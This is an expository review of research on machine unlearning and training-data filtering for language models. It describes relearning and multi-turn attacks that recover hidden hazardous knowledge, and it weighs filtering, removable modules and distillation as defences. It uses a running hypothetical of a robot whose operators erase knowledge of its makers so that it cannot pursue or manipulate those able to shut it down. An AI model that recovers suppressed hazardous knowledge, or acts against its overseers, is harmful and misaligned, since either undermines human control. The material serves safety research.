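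A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, practice on T might not uncover V. To approximate this case, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the withheld birthdays and was 82 percent on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the withheld birthdays back up to 83 percent. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge in this artificial case, but Deeb and Roger do not know how well that result carries over to more natural cases.

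The test also needs facts that don't help a model guess one another. This rules out abilities such as programming, where practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Much of what a robot knows about its makers is similarly connected, since a company's products suggest its industry, and its industry suggests the kinds of engineer it employs. Testers would have to use details that nobody could infer, such as the dates particular engineers joined.

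### Sentence form and conversation

Developers often train a model further to prepare it for new work, and this can restore forgotten knowledge even when the new material is harmless and doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage. The descriptions may have restored it because they covered the same subject. A benchmark called BLUR, which sorts retraining texts by how closely they relate to the forgotten subject, seemed to confirm this, since the closest texts restored the most.

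Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in this comparison. The collections of text differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a measurement at one fixed point can miss the peak. When they gave every collection the same number of updates and used the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, restored about as much as passages about Harry.

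They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and tested this with TOFU. After a model had unlearned ten fictitious authors, they checked whether it could still give their full names when asked about an author with a certain birthplace and date of birth. They retrained it either on other questions about the same authors or on requests for the full names of different authors. To compare the wording, they used the formula

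similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one letter, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. On average, the questions about other authors' names had a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the other questions about the same authors 0.23.

Retraining on similarly worded questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions brought the names back within a few updates. Many updates on questions about the same authors restored none of them, even though these questions contained the authors' names. SCRUB, a method designed for image classifiers, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or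 NPO, but retraining on similarly worded questions fully restored them.

The model learned about these invented authors late, yet their names returned, so unlearning can fail to remove even facts that were taught late. The result also suggests that operators could undo their own unlearning. Suppose they used many sentences of the form "The engineer who designed the arm is Okafor" to make a robot forget its makers. If they later used the same form to teach it who designed a competitor's machine, Okafor's name might come back. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget set in varied sentence structures before unlearning. They report that this reduced relearning, made forgetting faster and did less harm to the model's usefulness.

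Some knowledge returns without retraining. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, had versions of Llama 3 and Zephyr unlearn the biology part of WMDP. They asked the model each question, then either asked it to reconsider or, if it was wrong, told it so and asked again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | After a correction |
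|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 31.9 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 81.5 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9 | 28.9 | 71.6 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 25.1 | 54.3 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

A model that guesses on four-choice questions would get 25 percent right at first and, after being told which answers were wrong, a third of the rest, for a total of 50 percent. The gains after a correction are therefore less impressive than they look. A request to reconsider gives the model no information about the answer, so an improvement after one is clearer evidence of hidden knowledge. The Llama models treated with gradient ascent and NPO improved greatly, while the Zephyr models barely did.

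The models treated with RMU hardly improved, but they also responded less to what the user said. When Pan and Wang told the RMU-treated Llama model that an answer was wrong, it chose a different one only 18 percent of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. They interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper erasure. When they ruled out its first answer and made it choose again, it was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Conversation recovered very little from this model, but Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered most of what RMU had hidden, so a model that passes a test in conversation may still hold the knowledge.

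In another experiment, Pan and Wang held a longer conversation with each model before asking one test question. Llama models often regained some of the forgotten knowledge even when the conversation differed from the question in subject and format. For Zephyr, earlier questions in the same multiple-choice format restored the most knowledge, and a related subject strengthened the effect. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that form matters more than subject. The experiment is also relevant to agents because they receive a long series of instructions and corrections during their ordinary work.

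### Changing what is hard to change back

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why retraining works so well. A model's activations vary from text to text, mostly along a few directions called dominant components. Many minor components account for the rest of the variation. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the dominant components, and that retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. Changes along the minor components were more likely to last.

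Using a simplified mathematical model of training, they estimate the fraction of a change that retraining reverses:

fraction reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T).

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T equals 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95 percent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses 3 percent.

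Their remedy is to remove the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training concentrates on the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on a version of Llama that originally answered 57.6 percent of the computer security questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7 percent, and retraining raised it to 54.6 percent. With the new technique, accuracy after retraining was 53.9 percent, so the technique made almost no difference on its own.

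The technique helped more when combined with an earlier one called CIR, which removes dominant components from the updates to the weights. Xiao and colleagues applied both to a method that makes the outputs of some parts of each layer unlike the originals. Accuracy after retraining was 37.2 percent with CIR alone and 31.6 percent with both techniques, which is not far above guessing. With both, the model's MMLU score was within half a point of the original's.

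This is much better than anything Deeb and Roger found for knowledge from pretraining, but it may not mean the knowledge is gone. According to Xiao and colleagues' formula, changes to the minor components last because retraining reverses them slowly. A model can be slow to relearn a fact while its weights still contain information about it. Deeb and Roger had tested RepNoise, a technique that makes a model harder to retrain. After trying many training settings, they retrained the RepNoise model to the same accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model.

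A more direct test checks whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the knowledge. Nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models in which they chose the weights themselves. They took profiles of 1,200 fictitious people, including email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing dataset and divided them into six groups. They then continued pretraining two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights. Unlearning was meant to remove the people in three of the groups and keep those in the other three.

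Precision here is the probability that a weight chosen at random from the right places shows more sign of the unlearning than one chosen at random from elsewhere. A perfectly precise method would score 1, and one that changed weights indiscriminately would score 0.5. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first estimate where knowledge is stored and then edit there, scored 0.50. SimNPO, a refinement of NPO, scored between 0.51 and 0.52. SimNPO still made the models far less able to produce the personal data, so good results when questioning a model are almost no evidence that a method has found the right weights.

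For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple version of gradient ascent with a retain term the correct locations and let it change nothing else. As expected, its precision was high, at about 0.91. They then trained every unlearned model further to answer questions about other people, and repeatedly asked it for the forgotten data. The method with the correct locations leaked the fewest email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, and SimNPO was in between.

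Boglioni and colleagues infer that precision helps a method erase knowledge rather than hide it. Their evidence is less clear for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, which were as hard to recover after SimNPO as after the method given the locations. But SimNPO also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, compared with at most 1.5 for the other method, so it may have protected the numbers partly by damaging much else. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that knowledge in an ordinary network may not sit in any small set of weights. If so, there would be no right place for any method to find and edit.

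### Which kind of forgetting is enough?

Whether hidden knowledge counts as a failure depends on why someone wanted the model to forget it. Bogen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) treat removing data from a model and keeping content out of its outputs as different aims. A person who asks a company to delete their data may not care about the model's outputs at all. If a law requires the company to remove the data, stopping the model from repeating it would probably not be enough.

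Removing information from a model does not control its outputs either. Like the image generator that can still draw Mickey Mouse, a model retrained without a certain phone number could still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues add that controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what happens next, because people or other systems can use a harmless answer for a harmful purpose. They criticise the usual practice of judging unlearning by a model's answers, because a model is not the same as its answers.

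Deeb and Roger likewise want researchers to state whether their methods aim to remove information or to make it harder to reach. They accept that safety may not always require removal, since dangerous knowledge left in the weights might not matter if nobody could in practice get it out. But they consider it harder to establish that nobody could, because testers can't try every way of extracting it.

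*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) draws on ethics and the philosophy of knowledge to distinguish three cases. In the first, a system never had the knowledge or has forgotten it without a trace. Retraining without the data belongs here. In the second, the system has forgotten imperfectly, which is what most unlearning methods aim for. In the third, it still has the knowledge but doesn't act on it. Filters produce this third case, which the paper does not regard as true forgetting.

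Aslam and colleagues imagine a man named Dorian, whom anonymous posts falsely accuse of fraud. The posts disappear from the internet, but a language model has already learned them and repeats the accusation when somebody mentions him. Dorian wants the accusation removed completely, while the model should still know that he is an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. An approximate method might leave traces that somebody could later recover. A filter would be worse, because his complaint may be that the model holds the accusation at all. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records, where citizens can reasonably object that the state should not have them.

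The operators who want a robot to forget its makers object to hidden knowledge because they want to limit what the robot can pursue, not because they want to protect the makers' privacy. A robot that knows who can switch it off but does not act on this is safe only while its restraint lasts. That restraint is a propensity, and the operators wanted to erase the knowledge so that they would not have to depend on propensities.

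Aslam and colleagues also reject the assumption that complete forgetting is too expensive to demand. A moral demand is legitimate only if somebody can meet it. Nobody can wipe a memory from a friend's mind, but developers can retrain a model, so people harmed by its data may be entitled to ask for that. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from its training data and trained version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from scratch. It kept artists' work in the data despite their objections. Aslam and colleagues take this as evidence that developers sometimes could retrain but choose not to. Even this retraining could not affect copies of the earlier model, which still circulate online.

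## Can the knowledge be kept out while the network is trained?

Most of what a language model learns in pretraining survives later unlearning, so some researchers try to produce a network that never held the unwanted knowledge in usable form. Developers can remove the relevant text before training, which is called data filtering. They can also train on the text but confine what the network learns from it to weights they later delete. Or they can train a new network to imitate one that has already undergone unlearning.

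### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology filtered out of the training data. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their filter works in two stages because running even a small neural network over every pretraining document would take a lot of computation.

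The first stage of filtering searches documents for blocked terms. To make the list, the researchers had a language model pick out key terms from the 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had used as forget texts for RMU. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. A simple program searched for them in more than 400 million documents, and about 92 percent of the documents passed. Those with two or more blocked terms went on to the second stage, where a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples judged whether each document was about the forbidden subject. This stage used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the main model.

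A filter to remove information about a robot's makers could work the same way. Its list might include the names of the company, its products and its engineers. If one engineer is called Okafor, a document that mentions only that name would pass, since the surname is common. A document that mentions both Okafor and the company would go to the second stage, which should distinguish an interview with the engineer from a match report about a footballer called Okafor whose club the company sponsors.

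O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. In the strictest version, they skipped the filter's second stage and discarded every document with two blocked terms, which removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4 percent from a shorter final part. In a milder version, they used both stages for the final part and removed only 5 percent of its documents. They trained every model on the same amount of text so that a filtered model could not score lower merely because it had less training data.

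The unfiltered model answered just over half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, but this is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they measured how probable the model found each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions, though not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's activations on harmful text much as RMU does. The researchers found no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension outside biology.

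The two approaches differed much more under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

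O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a great obstacle. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good material, since even WMDP, which covers only relatively harmless knowledge, was expensive to produce. Material about a robot's makers is far easier to get because the company publishes much of it, and a robot that continued to train on web pages could come across it without an attack.

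A filtered model can also use the missing information as soon as somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even with it, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject, whether or not the model has learned any facts about it. Combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone, but no model withstood being retrained and then questioned with the abstract supplied. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the paper's lead author has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution for models whose weights anyone can download.

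The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, some subtle and some absurd, and added the results to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess. Developers who told a robot that an invented company made it might likewise teach it what kind of organisation to look for.

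The evidence for filtering comes mostly from factual subjects. Two other teams filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and some of their models became easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text, whereas knowledge of how to alter a virus comes from a small number of documents. They offer this as a guess. If it is right, filtering out text about the makers could leave a robot ignorant of them but hardly affect its tendency to manipulate people.

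### How much a filter misses

Anthropic's experiment with filtering had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text, this time removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would score 25 percent, the filter removed

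(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7, or about a third,

of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary science, prose and code did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that no useful ability suffered, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also knew little about the subject to begin with. They did not test whether retraining would restore what the filter had removed, so their result shows that filtering can be selective but not how durable its effect is.

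A result from Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They compared several classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best but was too expensive to run on everything, so they used a smaller model as the main filter and tried Claude as a second check on what it flagged. A model trained on text filtered with this second check did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real web pages.

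Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a document on one subject may contain a sentence on another. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. A company's name may likewise appear in a page about warehouses or a list of conference sponsors. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to produce models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, that know biology but not medicine.

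Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token to classify it, since "virus" may be a medical or a computing term. They tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged. In the first, the model still receives flagged tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a marker replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees the word.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computation it wasted. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the computation, the slowdown is 10. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when whole documents were filtered and more than 7,000 when single tokens were replaced. The models trained with replaced tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions, and one of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".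 Bringing the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level took 13 times as much medical text after replacing tokens as after RMU.

Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still recognise medical text as medical, apparently because it was unlike anything they had trained on. When they taught the models to decline health questions, the one trained with replaced tokens declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents was worse at learning to decline health questions, and it declined many ordinary ones too. A robot trained with a token filter might therefore learn to say that it can't discuss its makers, even though it doesn't know who they are. But if it can recognise the subject, it may also notice that the subject is missing, particularly if markers replace the names.

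### What developers filter in practice

Leading developers say little about their own filtering. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes its model card, which describes the model's training and tests. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had reused existing filters to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card and OpenAI's other statements indicate that it had also filtered data for GPT-4o.

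Google, Meta and Anthropic have also mentioned filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that nothing developers had published by 2025 gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, to protect their competitive position and because of the risk of copyright claims. She said they could certainly filter as thoroughly as her team had, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

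The published examples concern weapons and other harmful content. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also remove papers on how AI systems might deceive people, which is closer to removing a model's knowledge of its makers.

### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter that catches 99 percent of a million relevant documents still lets 10,000 through, and the model learns from them. Developers can catch more by lowering the filter's threshold, but then they also lose more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to work even when many documents have the wrong label or none. The network trains on everything, but the method steers what it learns from unwanted text into a small set of weights, which developers delete after training.

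In one experiment, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and wanted it to know only English. In each layer they reserved a small share of the network's units for Spanish, and the rest of the weights were general. Training then followed a different rule for each of three kinds of text:

- When the text is labelled as Spanish, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
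- When the text is labelled as English, the reserved weights are set to zero for the moment, so the general weights learn to manage without them.
- When the text has no reliable label, the whole network makes the prediction and all the weights can change.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

In practice, little Spanish leaks into the general weights under the third rule, even though unlabelled Spanish can change them. The labelled stories soon make the reserved weights good at Spanish. When an unlabelled Spanish story arrives, those weights already contribute most to predicting it, so they also receive most of the correction. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked it by measuring how strongly unlabelled text affected each set of weights, and found that Spanish mainly changed the reserved ones.

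To express how much Spanish still reached the general weights, they compared the finished model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

With filtering, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, the leakage of their method also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering may instead get harder as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite work on maliciously altered training data which found that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow, so a filter for a much larger collection of text would have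 to be more accurate.

The second experiment used labels with natural errors. It aimed to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia, using the topic labels that Wikipedia's own classification service assigns. Those labels apply to whole articles, so an article labelled as medicine may contain a lot of biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, and it preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But the model learned everything else slightly more slowly, as if it had lost 5 or 6 percent of its training computation.

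Retraining then showed how much each method had removed. After RMU, the model regained its original level in biology with 13 million tokens of biology text. It needed 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or the new method. Some of the new method's resistance to relearning may come from the model being a little worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early to match general performance, the new method's model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one.

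### Modules that can be switched off

These models are tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea further and tested it on models with up to 5 billion weights. Most of them work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research. They added a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, instead of reserving existing weights. Their main experiment had four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Developers can switch each subject's modules on or off, so they can get 16 versions of the model from one training run.

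Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with one trained normally on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on it as well as the normal model did after 60 percent of its training. Even perfectly filtering a subject out of the training data rarely brings the score near zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. In a test with children's stories, a model that had never read stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them. A model trained with the new method scored 0.61 with its module for that subject switched off.

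When every document had a correct label, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. So did a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then teaches it each subject through a separate low-rank update. When the researchers removed half of the labels, filtering and the low-rank method scored 0.85 on the subjects that were meant to be missing, while the module method scored 0.60. As in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, the modules absorbed much of the knowledge in the unlabelled text.

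In this test the missing labels were random. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, and Roland and colleagues list this among their unanswered questions. For example, a classifier would easily label pages that name the company that makes a robot, and a module could probably absorb similar pages that it missed. But the classifier would tend to miss all the indirect evidence, such as a manual whose style shows how the company's engineers think. If the labelled text contains nothing similar, the module may never specialise in it.

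The tests with larger models are encouraging because, as models grew, those with a subject switched off fell further behind models trained on everything at predicting text on that subject. But the larger models still predicted such text better than the smaller ones did. The researchers also tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and trained just one model at each of the two largest sizes.

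Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. But AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called it a promising way to make downloadable models safer, because developers could delete the modules before releasing the weights.

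Knowledge can also be separated by source instead of by subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network that gives each source of text, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own randomly chosen set of units. Switching off an article's units removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article, whereas gradient ascent and NPO damaged such facts and widely shared ones at similar rates. Separating by source suits a company that has to withdraw one document, but it is less useful to a robot's makers, because a fact that also appears in a dozen newspapers is not tied to any one source.

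### Copying only what an unlearned model does

Filtering and localisation both require developers to choose the unwanted subject before pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead start with a model that already has the knowledge and use distillation to train a student model without it.

They first showed that two models can behave almost identically and still differ in what their weights contain. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their predictions were nearly the same, even on Korean text. This is the best result that an unlearning method working on a model's outputs could achieve. But when they retrained the bilingual model on Korean, it learned the language far faster than the English model did. A third model, trained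 from random weights to imitate the English one in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The bilingual model had therefore kept its knowledge of Korean while learning to act as if it had none.

This suggests a remedy that needs no model trained on clean data. Developers apply an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the knowledge, and then train a network with random weights to imitate the result. At each point in a text, the student adjusts its predictions to reduce

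Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)), summed over all possible next words w,

where p is the probability that the teacher assigns to a word and q the probability that the student assigns. The sum is zero when the two agree on every word. Knowledge that has no effect on the teacher's predictions therefore has no effect on the student's training.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, on models with 100 million weights. One task was to forget Korean, and the other was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The students always relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

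A student can only be as good as its teacher, though. In the arithmetic task, the RMU model could still solve 62 percent of the problems it was supposed to keep and 6.8 percent of those it was supposed to lose. With another method, the model could solve 80 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second. The RMU model's student was also easier to retrain. A teacher that never names Okafor but still writes as though it knows who reviews its work would pass that behavior on to its student.

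Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Each weight becomes

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is a random number, β sets the amount of noise and α the amount of damage. If a weight is 0.50, N is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it has recovered at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the material to be kept. With more damage, less of the hidden knowledge survives, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as hard to retrain as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it needed 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The developers also had to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data,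 because the repair uses ordinary unlabelled text.

The method worked less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version to Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on WMDP. It made the biology and computer security knowledge harder to restore, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5 percent, and some other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and usefulness. The researchers think the cause was too little repair, because they only had enough computing power to use an amount of text equal to 0.015 percent of Gemma's original training data. A developer with more computing power could test whether more repair improves the results.

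### Cost, timing and scale

The table compares the main experiments. The last column shows how much retraining the researchers used to test each method. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments differed in their models, subjects and standards of success.

| Method | When developers choose the subject | Computation | Largest model tested | Retraining used in the tests |
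|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Before pretraining | Less than 1% extra, but a new training run for each version | 6.9 billion weights | 305 million tokens |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Before pretraining | 5–6% extra | 254 million weights | 92 million tokens, which restored the knowledge |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Before pretraining | About the same as normal training, for all versions together | 5 billion weights | About 0.5 million tokens |
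| Damage and repair (Lee and colleagues) | At any time | 60–80% of a new training run, on top of the original one | About 2 billion weights | 500 steps, for the 100-million-weight models |

For a developer who is about to train a model anyway, filtering is the cheapest option and has the strongest evidence. It becomes expensive when customers want different knowledge removed, because each version needs its own training run. For example, a hospital might want a robot that knows about medicine but not about its manufacturer, while the manufacturer's service department wants the reverse. Removable modules could supply both from one run, if the method works in models far larger than those Roland and colleagues tested.

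The operators in the original proposal are in a weaker position, because they probably bought a robot with a model that somebody else trained. They can't filter its pretraining data, and they can delete a module for the makers only if the makers chose to build one. In principle they could use distillation, if they have the weights, a large supply of ordinary text and enough money for most of a training run.

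Post-training can put the knowledge back, whichever method developers use. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would preserve or weaken the separation between modules. If developers use post-training to tell a model who made it, the model will learn about its makers even if its pretraining data was carefully filtered.

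## What else does the agent lose with the erased knowledge?

A robot uses much of what it knows about its makers for work that has nothing to do with them, so erasing that knowledge can make it worse at its job. For example, a hospital robot that carries drugs and equipment might have an arm designed by an engineer called Okafor. The table shows how this robot's knowledge of its makers overlaps with other things it needs to know.

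| Area | Knowledge of the makers | Other work that needs similar knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Okafor designed the arm | Understanding "design", "build" and "intend" in any instruction |
| Tools | Okafor's team put a guard over the hinge to protect fingers | Guessing what an unfamiliar guard or switch is for |
| Law | The company may be liable if the arm injures someone | Knowing who may approve a repair or sign for a controlled drug |
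| Medicine | The makers tested how hard the arm can press without bruising skin | Helping a patient out of bed |
| Manners | Visiting engineers expect prompt and truthful answers | Answering nurses and patients |
| Purpose | The makers built the robot to get drugs to patients on time | Judging which delivery is urgent |

The robot loses more of this as its operators extend the forget set. If they include only names and staff records, the robot keeps almost everything in the last column, but it still knows the company from its manuals. If they add the manuals, it no longer knows how to change its own battery. It still knows that companies employ engineers to design robots, which is enough to guess that some company made it. If they also add that knowledge about companies and engineers, it can't understand a manufacturer's recall notice for a faulty drug pump.

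Even then, the robot knows that people design useful objects for a purpose. If the operators erase that idea too, it loses its best clue to what an unfamiliar tool is for. Finally, they could erase the concept of a person, meaning someone who wants things and acts to get them. The robot would then be like the delivery robot that pushed through a crowd because it recognised only obstacles.

### Why the damage spreads

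Each weight in a network serves many pieces of knowledge, so a network that has learned how infections spread can use the same weights to predict text about flu and about biological weapons. Researchers call two subjects entangled when a network shares weights or activations between them. They had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more harmful to other knowledge, and *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this directly.

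The researchers needed models that had learned from the same text but differed in entanglement. They trained six models on Wikipedia and applied Shilov and colleagues' method, which steers what a network learns about biology into a few reserved weights, during 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training. They did not delete those weights afterwards. The more they used the method, the less the models' activations for biology articles resembled those for other articles. They then made every model unlearn biology and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting.

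With RMU and with a form of gradient ascent, the least entangled models lost only about a quarter as much on other subjects as the normally trained one. With a third method, which pushes all the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, the normally trained model lost only about 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, a difference within the margin of error. The models lost more on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers had left out of the retain set, than on more distant subjects. The special training may also have changed the models in other ways, but the experiment rules out differences in the text or the unlearning method as the cause of the gap between models. Operators who buy a finished robot will usually get the equivalent of the normally trained model, which was the most entangled.

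*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) suggests how gradient ascent does this damage. Facts with many strong connections to other facts were the easiest for a model to recall before unlearning, but the least likely to survive a version of gradient ascent. The proposed explanation is that such a fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so the training changes those weights repeatedly. Anything else that relies on the same weights would probably be damaged too.

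### How far it spreads

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured damage to knowledge at increasing distances from the target. The researchers took the subjects of the WMDP biology questions, found Wikipedia articles at varying distances from them in meaning, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about each article. For example, an article on the bacterium that causes anthrax is close to the anthrax attacks of 2001, and one on a data leak at a genetics company is slightly further away. They tested a version of Llama 3 on 352,961 questions before and after unlearning with eight methods.

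With every method, accuracy fell most on subjects near the target, and with nearly all of them it rose again as subjects got further away. ELM's effect on accuracy shrank smoothly with distance, while two other methods lowered accuracy at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU found only a slight loss, but few questions in a general test like MMLU concern subjects near the target.

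The methods also removed too little. The models did much better on new questions about the same subjects than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this to suggest that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. A robot might similarly lose some of what it knows about other companies' engineers but still know a good deal about its own engineers.

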